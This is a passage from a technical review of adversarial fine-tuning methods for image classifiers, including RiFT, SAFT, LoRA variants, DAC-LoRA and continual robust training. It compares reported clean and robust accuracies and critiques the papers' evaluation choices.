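Tuning raised clean accuracy by about two points whichever layers changed. Tuning all the layers gave slightly more than tuning only the least critical one, so selecting a layer added no clean accuracy, but it avoided a one-point loss of robustness. Even without selection, tuning raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0, a better trade-off than Zhang and colleagues got by adjusting the penalty in TRADES.

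Even that one point of robustness may be partly due to the interpolation rule. If Zhu and colleagues had applied the rule to every row, every robust accuracy in the table would be at least 53.53%, but the alternatives are all between 52.2% and 52.8%. The table therefore seems to compare a carefully chosen mixture of weights for RiFT with less carefully chosen weights for the alternatives. A fairer table would show the highest clean accuracy that each choice of layers can reach without losing more than 0.1 points of robustness.

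Zhu and colleagues plotted the full range of mixtures for several layers. On CIFAR-10, they report that the least critical layer was the only one they could change to improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness, which supports their method. On CIFAR-100, changing a highly critical layer also improved both clean and robust accuracy, though changing the least critical layer still gave the highest clean accuracy without a loss of robustness.

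The results for two or more layers are harder to reconcile with the idea of spare capacity. Tuning the two least critical layers together left robust accuracy slightly lower than tuning the whole network did. If both layers were nearly irrelevant to robustness, tuning them together should have preserved it almost as well as tuning one.

Zhu and colleagues point out that they score each layer with all the others held fixed, so the scores miss joint effects. Suppose an attack succeeds once the network's internal signals shift by more than 1.0, and changes to either of two layers can shift them by 0.6. Each layer looks harmless when scored alone, but together they can shift the signals by 1.2, which is enough for the attack to succeed. Scoring pairs or groups of layers would reveal this but require many more calculations.

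Even tuning only the last layer, which has about 5,000 weights in a ResNet-18 for ten classes, recovered nearly as much clean accuracy as tuning all 11 million. Perhaps the network needs only a small shift in the boundaries between classes, which many layers could provide. Alternatively, the running averages in batch normalisation may have adapted to clean images in every run, since they can change even when the weights are frozen. Zhu and colleagues don't describe how they handled these averages during fine-tuning. Recomputing them on clean images without training any weights would show how much of the gain they explain.

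### Selection on the test set

Zhu and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the adversarially trained checkpoint, the fine-tuned checkpoint and the value of α. They also raised the fine-tuning learning rate if the resulting network was still more robust than the original. Each of these choices fits the method slightly to the test images, which a separate validation set would have avoided.

The effect is probably too small to explain a gain of two points. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 83% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and two networks that differ in one layer will share much of that error. The gains of 0.3 or 0.4 points after TRADES, MART and AWP are less certain. Choosing the starting checkpoint by its robust accuracy did give the baseline the benefit of early stopping.

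### Results under AutoAttack

PGD-10 is the only attack on inputs in the RiFT paper's main results, and it is a fairly weak one. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 82.92% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 51.81% under PGD-10 and 46.74% under AutoAttack. A similar gap would put RiFT's ResNet-18 at about 48.6% under AutoAttack.

Confusing PGD-10 with AutoAttack can change how methods rank. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) compares 18 earlier methods and lists RiFT's PGD-10 accuracy of 53.65% as its AutoAttack accuracy. RiFT therefore ranks as the most robust of the 18 and has the highest Natural-Robustness Ratio, 65.3. With a robust accuracy of 48.6%, its ratio would be about 61, below CURE's 63.2.

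In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran RiFT with its released code and measured robustness with AutoAttack. Two of their 18 RiFT results exactly duplicate other rows and must be copying errors. RiFT raised clean accuracy in 15 of the remaining 16 comparisons and AutoAttack accuracy in 14. The table shows some of these comparisons.

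| Network, dataset and training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, plain | 85.04% → 85.57% | 44.28% → 46.21% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, plain | 87.57% → 87.85% | 48.18% → 48.74% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.02% → 84.75% | 46.98% → 48.24% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, MART | 57.92% → 56.15% | 22.19% → 23.92% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES | 49.95% → 51.91% | 14.80% → 13.94% |

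These results make it unlikely that RiFT's gains depend on a weak attack. However, some of the robustness gains are puzzlingly large. Training one layer on clean images raised the plain ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy by 1.9 points, although Zhu and colleagues had found almost no change under PGD-10.

A weak baseline could account for much of this gain. Wang and Ding's PGD-trained network, which has nearly the same design, is within 0.3 points of the RiFT result on clean images and is 1.5 points more robust, without any fine-tuning. If Gonçalves and colleagues used an overfitted baseline but applied RiFT to a better checkpoint, part of the apparent gain would come from the checkpoint.

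### Tuning the most critical layers instead

Two later methods also score layers, but they train the highest-scoring ones. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* measures how much each layer amplifies an attack's disturbance. If the attack moves the signals entering a layer by 2 units and those leaving it by 6, the layer scores 3, after an adjustment for the number of signals. The method trains about 5% of the layers with an adversarial loss and reselects them every ten passes.

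RiFT and CLAT choose different layers because they train on different data. RiFT trains on clean data, which can damage robustness, so it changes the layer where damage is least likely. CLAT changes the most vulnerable layers because adversarial training can repair them.

The choice of layers mattered a lot in CLAT's experiments. On a ResNet-18, tuning the highest-scoring layers gave 83.89% clean accuracy and 42.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, while tuning random layers gave 78.02% and 33.50%. The comparison with full-parameter training is less reliable. The baseline's clean and PGD accuracies, 81.46% and 53.63%, are identical to Zhu and colleagues', but its AutoAttack accuracy is only 40.48%. The 13-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is much larger than usual, so the figures may come from two different networks.

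*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a score much closer to MRC. The score is also based on the largest rise in adversarial loss that a limited change to one layer can cause, but it approximates that rise by the size of the layer's gradient, so a single backward pass scores every layer. The method then tunes the highest-scoring layers of vision transformers on attacked images, using an optimiser that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. On DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, this gave 82.36% clean accuracy and 50.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 79.15% and 45.38% when the layers were chosen at random.

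Gopal and colleagues also tested RiFT, and it did badly on two small transformers. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 48.10% to 44.32% on DeiT-Ti and from 50.86% to 45.93% on ViT-S. It also fell on a WideResNet, from 57.40% to 55.01%. Only the ResNet-18 improved, from 53.63% to 54.65%, but the second figure may be a misprint, since Zhu and colleagues started from the same accuracy and reported 53.65%.

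Drops of two to five points in robust accuracy are hard to reconcile with RiFT's interpolation rule, which would reject any mixture that lost more than 0.1 points under PGD-10. Ten extra attack steps are unlikely to explain the difference, so these tests may have skipped the interpolation or started from different checkpoints. The results also omit RiFT's clean accuracy, so they don't show whether the transformers improved on clean data as they lost robustness.

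## SAFT: adversarial fine-tuning of five per cent of a pretrained model

Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT), by Wang and colleagues, makes an undefended network robust by training about 5% of its individual weights, whereas RiFT changes one layer of a network that is already robust. The other weights keep their original values, so SAFT is a more direct test of whether frozen weights preserve clean accuracy than CURE, whose mask changes at every step. The resulting networks are usually slightly less robust than those from full-parameter training, and they are also less accurate on clean images.

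### Choosing the weights once

SAFT chooses its weights in a calibration phase that lasts one pass through the training data. The program runs ordinary adversarial training and records the average size of each weight's gradient on attacked images:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\big|\nabla_{\theta_i} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\big|\,\Big]$$

This score is the weight's adversarial gradient saliency. The formula takes absolute values before averaging, so opposite gradients from different images don't cancel out, as they can in CURE's score. The mask is 1 for the highest-scoring 5% of weights, which Wang and colleagues call robustness-critical parameters, and 0 for the rest. The main training run then uses this mask for 40 passes.

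Most of the experiments use vision transformers, and the search covers only their large attention and feed-forward matrices. In ViT-B, the main network, these matrices hold nearly all of the 85.2 million weights. Five per cent would be about 4.2 million, but Wang and colleagues report 3.1 million trainable weights, or 3.6% of the network, and don't explain the difference.

The frozen weights keep their original values only if the program undoes the changes from the calibration phase before the main run. During the main run, the optimiser stores momentum only for the selected weights, so it can't move frozen weights as CURE's can. These transformers also have no batch-normalisation averages that could shift.

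Storing less also saves memory. Peak memory on ViT-B fell from 6.55 GiB with full-parameter training to 5.58 GiB with SAFT, compared with 6.13 GiB for LoRA, which trains small added matrices. For a network with N weights, of which a share ρ is trainable, the saving is at least

$$4kN(1-\rho)\ \text{bytes}$$

where k is the number of values the optimiser stores for each weight. For a transformer with 632 million weights and the Adam optimiser, which stores two values per weight, this comes to about 4.5 GiB. Training is no faster than full-parameter training, because the program still computes every gradient before discarding most of them.

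### Evidence that robustness depends on few weights

On CIFAR-10, the top 5% of ViT-B's weights held 67.7% of the total saliency, compared with the 5% they would hold if every weight had the same average gradient. The share was 61.9% on CIFAR-100 and 63.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, but only 43.2% in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works mainly through a small set of weights. They don't report this share for clean training, so the concentration may be common to all fine-tuning of large networks.

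They also set some of the weights in an adversarially trained ViT-B to zero and tested it without retraining. The last column of the table shows accuracy under PGD-20 divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack.

| Weights set to zero | Clean | PGD-20 | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 43.60% | 51% |
| Random 5% | 81.83% | 39.48% | 48% |
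| Random 10% | 66.46% | 32.18% | 48% |
| Highest-saliency 5% | 29.82% | 3.70% | 12% |

Setting the highest-saliency weights to zero nearly eliminated robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 55 points. Both kinds of accuracy therefore depend on the weights that SAFT trains.

Wang and colleagues point out that robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion than clean accuracy. Part of that fall was unavoidable, since a network that gets 70% of clean images wrong can't be robust on them. The last column allows for this and still shows a sharp drop. But any heavy damage to a network might make its remaining correct answers easier to overturn. In a SAFT-trained network, setting the largest 5% of weights to zero left 62.69% clean accuracy and 18.75% under PGD-20, so only 30% of correct answers survived the attack, even though the weights were chosen only by size. A fairer comparison would remove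 weights by each rule until clean accuracy had fallen by the same amount.

The selection depends little on the attack. Wang and colleagues repeated it with PGD-20, PGD-100, a 20-step Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, and any two of the resulting sets shared between 83% and 92% of their weights.

### Results against full-parameter training and LoRA

The table shows clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy for the seven main settings. "Plain" means ordinary PGD adversarial training, and Swin-B is a transformer about the size of ViT-B with a different attention mechanism.

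| Setting | Full-parameter | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, plain | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10, plain | 83.09 / 40.53 | 75.57 / 34.97 | 78.13 / 38.47 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10, plain | 72.00 / 35.92 | 67.29 / 29.85 | 67.37 / 33.20 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100, plain | 64.14 / 22.58 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 62.60 / 21.80 |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet, plain | 58.82 / 14.92 | 55.53 / 4.89 | 54.40 / 14.34 |
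| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 86.24 / 41.38 | 86.26 / 38.00 | 87.00 / 41.04 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, MART | 75.91 / 44.73 | 66.66 / 38.00 | 70.68 / 40.50 |

SAFT was more robust than LoRA in every setting and more accurate on clean images in all but one. It also did better than DoRA, a stronger variant of LoRA. On ViT-B, DoRA reached 80.16% accuracy on clean images and 40.29% under AutoAttack.

SAFT had lower clean accuracy than full-parameter training in six of the seven settings, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. It was more robust only on ViT-B with plain training on CIFAR-10, by 0.45 points. In the other five settings where clean accuracy fell, robust accuracy fell too, so SAFT was not simply trading clean accuracy for robustness. Wang and colleagues describe the robustness gap on ViT-S and Swin-B as about 1%, but under AutoAttack it is 2.1 points on ViT-S and 2.7 on Swin-B. They acknowledge that clean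 accuracy is lower in most settings.

The exception is TRADES, where SAFT gained 0.76 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.34 points of robustness. On a test set of 10,000 images, differences this small could easily be noise.

### Did the network already know CIFAR-10?

Frozen weights can preserve what a network learned about a task from clean data only if it learned that task before adversarial training. Wang and colleagues say their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but they do not say whether they fine-tuned the networks on clean CIFAR-10 images before adversarial training.

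Several details suggest that they did. Their results include an undefended ViT-B with 96.26% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so such a network existed. SAFT also freezes the final classification layer. An ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs and would need a new layer for ten classes, and it would be strange to start that layer at random values and never train it. It would also be strange not to train the layer that reads in image patches, since it had to be adapted to much smaller patches.

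But SAFT's training schedule closely follows that of *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which started from ImageNet weights with a random classification layer. *FullLoRA* also lists a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, but only for comparison. SAFT probably started from a network already trained on CIFAR-10, but the description is not clear enough to be sure.

Changing the share of trainable weights shows what freezing did for clean accuracy in either case:

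| Share of weights trained | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.51% | 40.82% |
| 3% | 81.56% | 41.20% |
| 5% | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| 7% | 82.66% | 41.68% |
| 100% | 85.04% | 41.16% |

Whichever weights the network started from, clean accuracy was highest when every weight could change, which is the opposite of what the preservation hypothesis predicts. If the network started with 96.26% clean accuracy, changing only 1% of its weights lowered that accuracy by nearly 15 points, while changing all of them lowered it by 11. If it started from ImageNet weights alone, it had not yet learned anything about CIFAR-10 to preserve, though freezing could still have protected general visual features.

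Wang and colleagues suggest that freezing weights makes the network less able to fit clean examples. The results in the table fit this explanation, but slow learning would produce the same pattern. A network with few trainable weights may need more passes over the data or a higher learning rate, and all the runs seem to have used the same schedule.

The choice of loss affected SAFT's clean accuracy more than the size of the mask did. Replacing plain adversarial training with TRADES raised clean accuracy from 82.55% to 87.00% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.6 points. TRADES trains on clean images directly, which may help a small set of weights fit them. With TRADES, LoRA also matched full-parameter training on clean images, so the benefit isn't specific to SAFT's choice of weights.

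### Does it matter which weights are trained?

Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B with three other masks of the same size, using the same schedule and random seed:

| How the 5% were chosen | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.32% | 11.92% |
| Largest weights | 38.32% | 22.18% |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33% | 25.36% |
| Largest gradients on attacked images (SAFT) | 82.55% | 44.41% |

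The mask based on clean gradients shared 31% of its weights with SAFT's mask, but fine-tuning with it gave 28 points lower accuracy on clean images than fine-tuning with SAFT's did.

However, the two masks also differ in how far their weights can move. Since the top 5% hold 67.7% of the total saliency, their gradients are on average about 13.5 times as large as those of a random 5%. At the same learning rate, a plain gradient step will initially move SAFT's weights about 13.5 times as far in total. The random mask may have failed partly because its weights barely moved. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for full-parameter training, 1 when they trained only a few components and 5 for LoRA, so the best rate depends on which parameters are trained. Tuning the rate separately for each mask would show how much the choice of weights matters.

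The mask based on clean gradients has another problem if the network had already been trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Gradients on those images would then be close to zero even for essential weights, as in CURE, so a few misclassified images could determine the ranking of the weights.

An obvious alternative to choosing the largest weights is to train the smallest. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, because the large weights probably hold the most important features from pretraining. They studied ordinary fine-tuning on clean data and found that weights with large gradients tend to be small.

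They illustrated this with a small network that had learned to imitate a two-neuron "teacher" and then had to learn the output of a third neuron. The network learned the third neuron and kept the first two when they trained its smallest weights, but training the weights with the largest gradients damaged what it had already learned. SAFT also selects weights with large gradients, so it may cause similar damage.

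The evidence from clean fine-tuning is mixed. An earlier and unrelated method, also called *SAFT*, trains only the weights with the largest gradients to stop CLIP from forgetting its general knowledge. In Wang and colleagues' ViT-B, 5.27% of the largest 5% of weights were also in the robustness-critical set, about what chance would give. If attacked images produced large gradients mainly in small weights, the overlap should have been lower. A SAFT run that trained only the smallest weights would be a useful additional control.

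### Overfitting and the gains in robustness

Wang and colleagues attribute SAFT's small robustness advantage over full-parameter training on ViT-B to reduced robust overfitting. Gopal and colleagues argue that vision transformers are especially prone to overfitting in adversarial training because they have so many weights. But Swin-B has as many weights as ViT-B, and SAFT was less robust than full-parameter training on Swin-B. Comparing each run's best and final checkpoints would test the explanation directly, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

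Their results on unfamiliar images give the explanation some support. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur, here at their strongest setting. The table shows ViT-B's clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack), followed by its accuracy under the PGD-20 attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
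| Full-parameter | 85.04 / 43.60 | 72.80 / 25.05 | 69.58 / 25.21 |
| LoRA | 79.51 / 41.58 | 66.50 / 27.10 | 65.50 / 26.79 |
| SAFT | 82.55 / 44.41 | 70.00 / 28.20 | 68.29 / 27.86 |

SAFT's lead in robustness over full-parameter training grows from 0.8 points on the ordinary test set to 3.2 on CIFAR-10.1. LoRA goes from two points behind full-parameter training to two points ahead. Both methods restrict the update, though in quite different ways, so the restriction itself may help robustness carry over to new images.

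Full-parameter training, however, had the highest clean accuracy of the three methods on all five shifted datasets that Wang and colleagues tried, although it led SAFT by only 0.04 points on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. If SAFT's frozen weights had preserved general visual knowledge that full-parameter training destroyed, one would expect SAFT to do better than full-parameter training on unfamiliar images.

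Training few weights doesn't always prevent overfitting. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, a ResNet-50 reached 49.45% accuracy under AutoAttack when the method reselected the trainable layers every ten epochs. When the layers stayed fixed, it reached 46.08%, slightly below the 46.22% from full-parameter training. The paper attributes the lower accuracy with fixed layers to overfitting.

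SAFT's mask is fixed too, although the set of high-saliency weights changes during training. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the scores, 96% of the original selection was still in the top group after one pass, but only 56% after ten, and the overlap then stayed about the same until the end. They call the fixed mask "workable" rather than optimal and have not tested reselection. Reselecting might improve robustness, but more weights would then lose their original values.

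### LoRA does better in other experiments

SAFT's advantage over LoRA depends on how well the LoRA baselines were trained. One of them, LNLoRA, comes from Yuan and colleagues, who noticed that clean-trained and adversarially trained transformers differ most in their normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals before each main block. Ordinary LoRA adds a correction BAx to a frozen layer's output Wx, where A and B are the small trained matrices. LNLoRA normalises the input to the correction first:

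$$h = Wx + BA\left(\alpha\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the signals in x, and training adjusts the scale α and the offset β. The correction can therefore adapt to signals of a different size while the original normalisation layers stay frozen. The full method, which Yuan and colleagues call FullLoRA, also adds these modules to the patch-embedding layer and the final classifier, which LoRA does not usually modify.

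Both groups trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs with the same perturbation limit of 8/255 but got very different results. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

| Method | Wang and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter training | 85.04 / 41.16 | 82.83 / 48.26 |
| LoRA | 79.51 / 38.63 | 84.11 / 45.13 |
| LNLoRA / FullLoRA | 79.59 / 39.07 | 87.16 / 46.97 |
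| SAFT | 82.55 / 41.61 | – |

Yuan and colleagues' ordinary LoRA beats SAFT on both measures, and their FullLoRA beats SAFT by about five points on each. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues list a single initial rate of 0.04, which, if they also used it for LoRA, was 1/125 of Yuan and colleagues' rate of 5. The pretrained networks may also have differed, since Yuan and colleagues' clean-trained ViT-B reached 98.65%. These differences make it unsafe to conclude, as Wang and colleagues do, that LoRA's low-rank form limits its performance.

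FullLoRA is the best evidence here that restricting updates can raise clean accuracy. Compared with full-parameter training, it gained 4.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.3 points of robustness, a far better trade-off than Zhang and colleagues got by adjusting the penalty in TRADES. Its adversarial training used no clean images, so they can't explain the gain. The pretrained weights came from ImageNet, so any preserved knowledge was about images in general, not CIFAR-10.

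The gain was not consistent across networks and datasets. On Swin-B, clean accuracy rose by 2.4 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by the same amount. On ViT-S, both fell by about a point. On CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by less than half a point, while robustness fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points.

Tighter restrictions didn't help either. Reducing the rank of the added matrices from 32 to 8 lowered ViT-B's clean accuracy from 87.12% to 84.52% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.94% to 45.10%. Training only the patch-reading layer gave 41.14% clean accuracy and 15.13% AutoAttack accuracy, which fits the earlier doubts that changing only the first layers can make a transformer robust.

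LoRA can also do much worse than full-parameter training on clean images. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, applying LoRA to an adversarially trained WideResNet lowered clean accuracy from 87.41% to 73.36% and raised accuracy under PGD attack by only 0.8 points.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in a method called CAAT. Like SAFT, CAAT first looks for the weights that contribute most to robustness. It then applies parameter-efficient tuning to the matrices that contain enough of them. CAAT trains about 6% of the weights in a large vision transformer, and robustness is 4.3% lower than with plain adversarial training.

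### DAC-LoRA and the strength of the attack

In *DAC-LoRA*, Umrajkar (2025) used LoRA to adapt CLIP to new classification tasks with only four training images per class. All the versions he compared freeze CLIP's original weights and train only low-rank matrices. They differ in their training images and loss, which greatly affect clean accuracy.

DAC-LoRA begins with weak attacks and gradually strengthens them. It measures how close an attack is to the strongest one possible with a score called the first-order stationary condition:

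$$c = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 - \langle \delta, g\rangle$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and δ is the current change to the image. The left-hand term is the largest rise in loss that any permitted change could produce if the gradient stayed constant, and the right-hand term is the rise that the current change produces. Suppose an image has two pixel values, with a gradient of (3, −1) and a limit of 2. The largest possible rise is 2 × (3 + 1) = 8. A change of (2, 0) produces a rise of 6, so its score is 2. A change of (2, −2) produces a rise of 8, so its score is 0.

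The attack on each image stops when its score falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.1 and falls steadily to zero, so later attacks have to come closer to the maximum. The loss also includes a penalty, similar to the one in TRADES, for differences between CLIP's internal representations of the clean and attacked images.

The table shows clean accuracy followed by PGD accuracy for ViT-B/16, one of the two CLIP models that Umrajkar tested.

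| Training | Caltech101 (objects) | DTD (textures) | Oxford Pets | UCF101 (human actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, clean images | 95.16 / 29.19 | 63.73 / 6.68 | 80.99 / 10.08 | 80.44 / 4.00 |
| LoRA, fixed attack | 82.60 / 61.01 | 37.59 / 19.50 | 4.80 / 3.24 | 1.14 / 1.14 |
| DAC-LoRA | 94.20 / 72.86 | 55.20 / 31.44 | 81.98 / 44.45 | 71.85 / 37.75 |

With a fixed attack, accuracy on UCF101 fell to about chance level for 101 classes, even though every original weight was unchanged. DAC-LoRA avoided the collapse but lost more than eight points of clean accuracy on two of the four datasets. Umrajkar didn't compare against full-parameter adversarial training, so the results don't show whether LoRA itself protected any clean accuracy.

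The comparison with the fixed attack is also hard to interpret. DAC-LoRA used a limit of 2/255, but the limit for the fixed attack is not stated. If it was the 8/255 given in the general settings, the stronger attack could have caused the collapse. The penalty on internal descriptions may also have helped DAC-LoRA, independently of the gradual schedule.

DAC-LoRA is probably less robust than the table's figures suggest. Umrajkar gives the test limit as 8/255, but his supplementary results list the same robust accuracies under 2/255, and accuracies at 8/255 of only 27.45% on Oxford Pets and 26.38% on UCF101. He didn't test any of the networks with AutoAttack.

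## Learning new attacks or new tasks one after another

When a network trains against one attack on one dataset, forgetting is hard to distinguish from the loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with robustness. It is easier to see when the network trains on several attacks or several sets of classes in turn. The network can then lose clean accuracy, robustness to earlier attacks on the same images, or robustness on earlier tasks whose classes are no longer in the training data. A method that prevents one of these losses may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

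### Artificial replay with no stored images

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, trained a WideResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images, FGSM attacks and PGD attacks in different orders. At each stage the network saw only the current kind of image. Their method, Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), keeps a frozen copy of the network from the previous stage and makes two kinds of artificial image from the new attacked ones:

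- It adds random noise to an attacked image and then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases it.
- It blends two attacked images, for example 60% of a cat and 40% of a ship.

Training penalises the network when its answers on these noisy images differ from the frozen copy's. This is output matching, also called distillation, with the noisy images standing in for the missing old data. The noise partly breaks up the new attack's pattern, and each image stays close to the original photograph, as the earlier attacked images did. Another penalty keeps the network's answers on each new attacked image close to its answers on the noisy version.

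The table shows accuracy after two stages of training. "Joint training" uses both kinds of image at once.

| Method | Clean images, then PGD: clean / PGD | PGD, then clean images: clean / PGD | PGD, then FGSM: PGD / FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 71.09 / 45.52 | 83.59 / 15.19 | 17.14 / 60.24 |
| EWC | 69.38 / 41.46 | 61.70 / 30.25 | 24.44 / 45.18 |
| Feature extraction | 40.04 / 30.90 | 75.02 / 45.54 | 42.51 / 44.54 |
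| AIR | 75.53 / 45.14 | 77.02 / 41.21 | 43.00 / 52.26 |
| Joint training | 72.58 / 44.86 | 72.58 / 44.86 | 42.56 / 49.81 |

With plain training, a network trained last on PGD images had about 45% accuracy under PGD. This fell to 17% after further training on FGSM images, or to 15% after further training on clean images. AIR kept it above 41% in both cases.

The drop in accuracy after FGSM training may be due to catastrophic overfitting from single-step training rather than forgetting in the usual sense. The plain network has low accuracy under PGD but unusually high accuracy under FGSM. The gap is wider on handwritten digits, with 96.96% under FGSM and 2.56% under PGD. A network trained only on FGSM images might have done just as badly. The drop after training on clean images is better evidence of forgetting, because that training used no single-step attack.

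AIR also ended with 4.4 points more clean accuracy than plain training, at almost the same robustness, when training moved from clean images to PGD attacks. But the baseline is weak, since Gowda and colleagues report clean accuracy and robustness about ten points higher than AIR's for ordinary adversarial training of the same network design. Zhou and Hua also didn't test any of the networks with AutoAttack.

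Feature extraction is the method in the table closest to a selective update. As Li and Hoiem use the term, it means freezing the network's earlier layers and training a classifier on top of them. Freezing clean-trained layers and training on PGD images gave the worst clean accuracy in the table. The reverse order, with PGD-trained layers frozen before training on clean images, beat joint training on both measures. This fits Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that late layers can learn from clean images on top of robust early layers, but can't supply the robustness themselves.

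### Attacks that change images in different ways

FGSM and PGD search for the same kind of change within the same limit, so a network that withstands PGD should mostly withstand FGSM too. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) used attacks that differ more. Their main sequence starts with an ℓ2 attack, which limits the combined size of all the pixel changes. The next three are StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly; the usual attack, which limits the change to each pixel; and Recolor, which alters colours. The network trains for 100 passes on the first attack and ten on each new one.

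Their method rests on a bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks:

$$L_1(h) - L_2(h) \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\max_{x' \in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2 + \max_{x' \in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\right) + D$$

Here h(x) is the list of class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, C₁ and C₂ are the changes each attack permits, M₁ limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores, and D accounts for the finite sample of n images. If one attack can move an image's scores by a distance of 3 and the other by 1, the scores of the two attacked versions are at most 4 apart, so their losses differ by at most 4M₁.

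This suggests limiting how far an attack can move the scores. The penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR), is

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

where m is the number of training images. It resembles the penalty in TRADES but measures straight-line distance between scores. To save time, the program approximates the maximum with a single attack step. Every weight can change, and the penalty makes no reference to the earlier network.

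The theorem motivates the method less directly than it may appear to, because it compares two attacks on one network, whereas forgetting is a difference between the network before and after fine-tuning. A network could satisfy the bound by being equally vulnerable to both attacks.

The penalty nevertheless made a large difference on CIFAR-10. The table shows what happened when the ℓ2-trained network was fine-tuned on StAdv alone.

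| Network | Clean | ℓ2 attack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, before fine-tuning | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% |
| No penalty, after | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% |
| ALR, before fine-tuning | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% |
| ALR, after | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% |

With the penalty, the network lost about eight points of robustness to the earlier attack and two points of clean accuracy, compared with 24 and ten without it.

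At the next stage, the unpenalised network was fine-tuned on the per-pixel attack. Its clean accuracy rose from 80.89% to 87.99%, but its accuracy under StAdv, the earlier attack, fell from 54.50% to 11.17%.

The effect of ALR on clean accuracy depends on when in training it is used. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points in the initial training, but clean accuracy was higher with it after every fine-tuning stage. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Dai and colleagues started from networks trained without ALR and added it only during fine-tuning. Across 144 pairs of attacks, it usually raised union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack considered, by as much as 8.66 points, but it clearly lowered clean accuracy. Perhaps the CIFAR-10 networks had already lost most of the clean accuracy they would lose to ALR before fine-tuning began.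 On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning with ALR was generally no better than fine-tuning without it.

Replaying old attacks protected robustness better than the ALR penalty did. After all four attacks on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on only the newest one left 2.49% union accuracy, and adding ALR raised this to 19.20%. Replay, which samples from all the known attacks, gave 29.44% without ALR and 34.92% with it. Replay without ALR had lower clean accuracy, at 86.64% compared with 90.41% for fine-tuning on only the newest attack. For this form of replay, the defender keeps the original training images and the code for each attack, and computes fresh attacks against the current network without having to store attacked images.

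### Restricting the direction of weight changes

Old attacks are easy to recreate, but old images may be gone. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, studied networks that learn a series of tasks without access to earlier data. Their method, Double Gradient Projection (DGP), extends an earlier one called Gradient Projection Memory (GPM). For each layer l, it tries to satisfy two conditions:

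$$X^l\,\Delta W^l = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^l = 0$$

X stands for the old images, Xˡ for the layer's inputs when the network processes them, and ΔWˡ for the change in the layer's weights. The left-hand condition, which GPM also uses, preserves the layer's outputs on old images. The right-hand condition preserves the layer's response to small changes in those images, so that a network insensitive to attacks stays that way.

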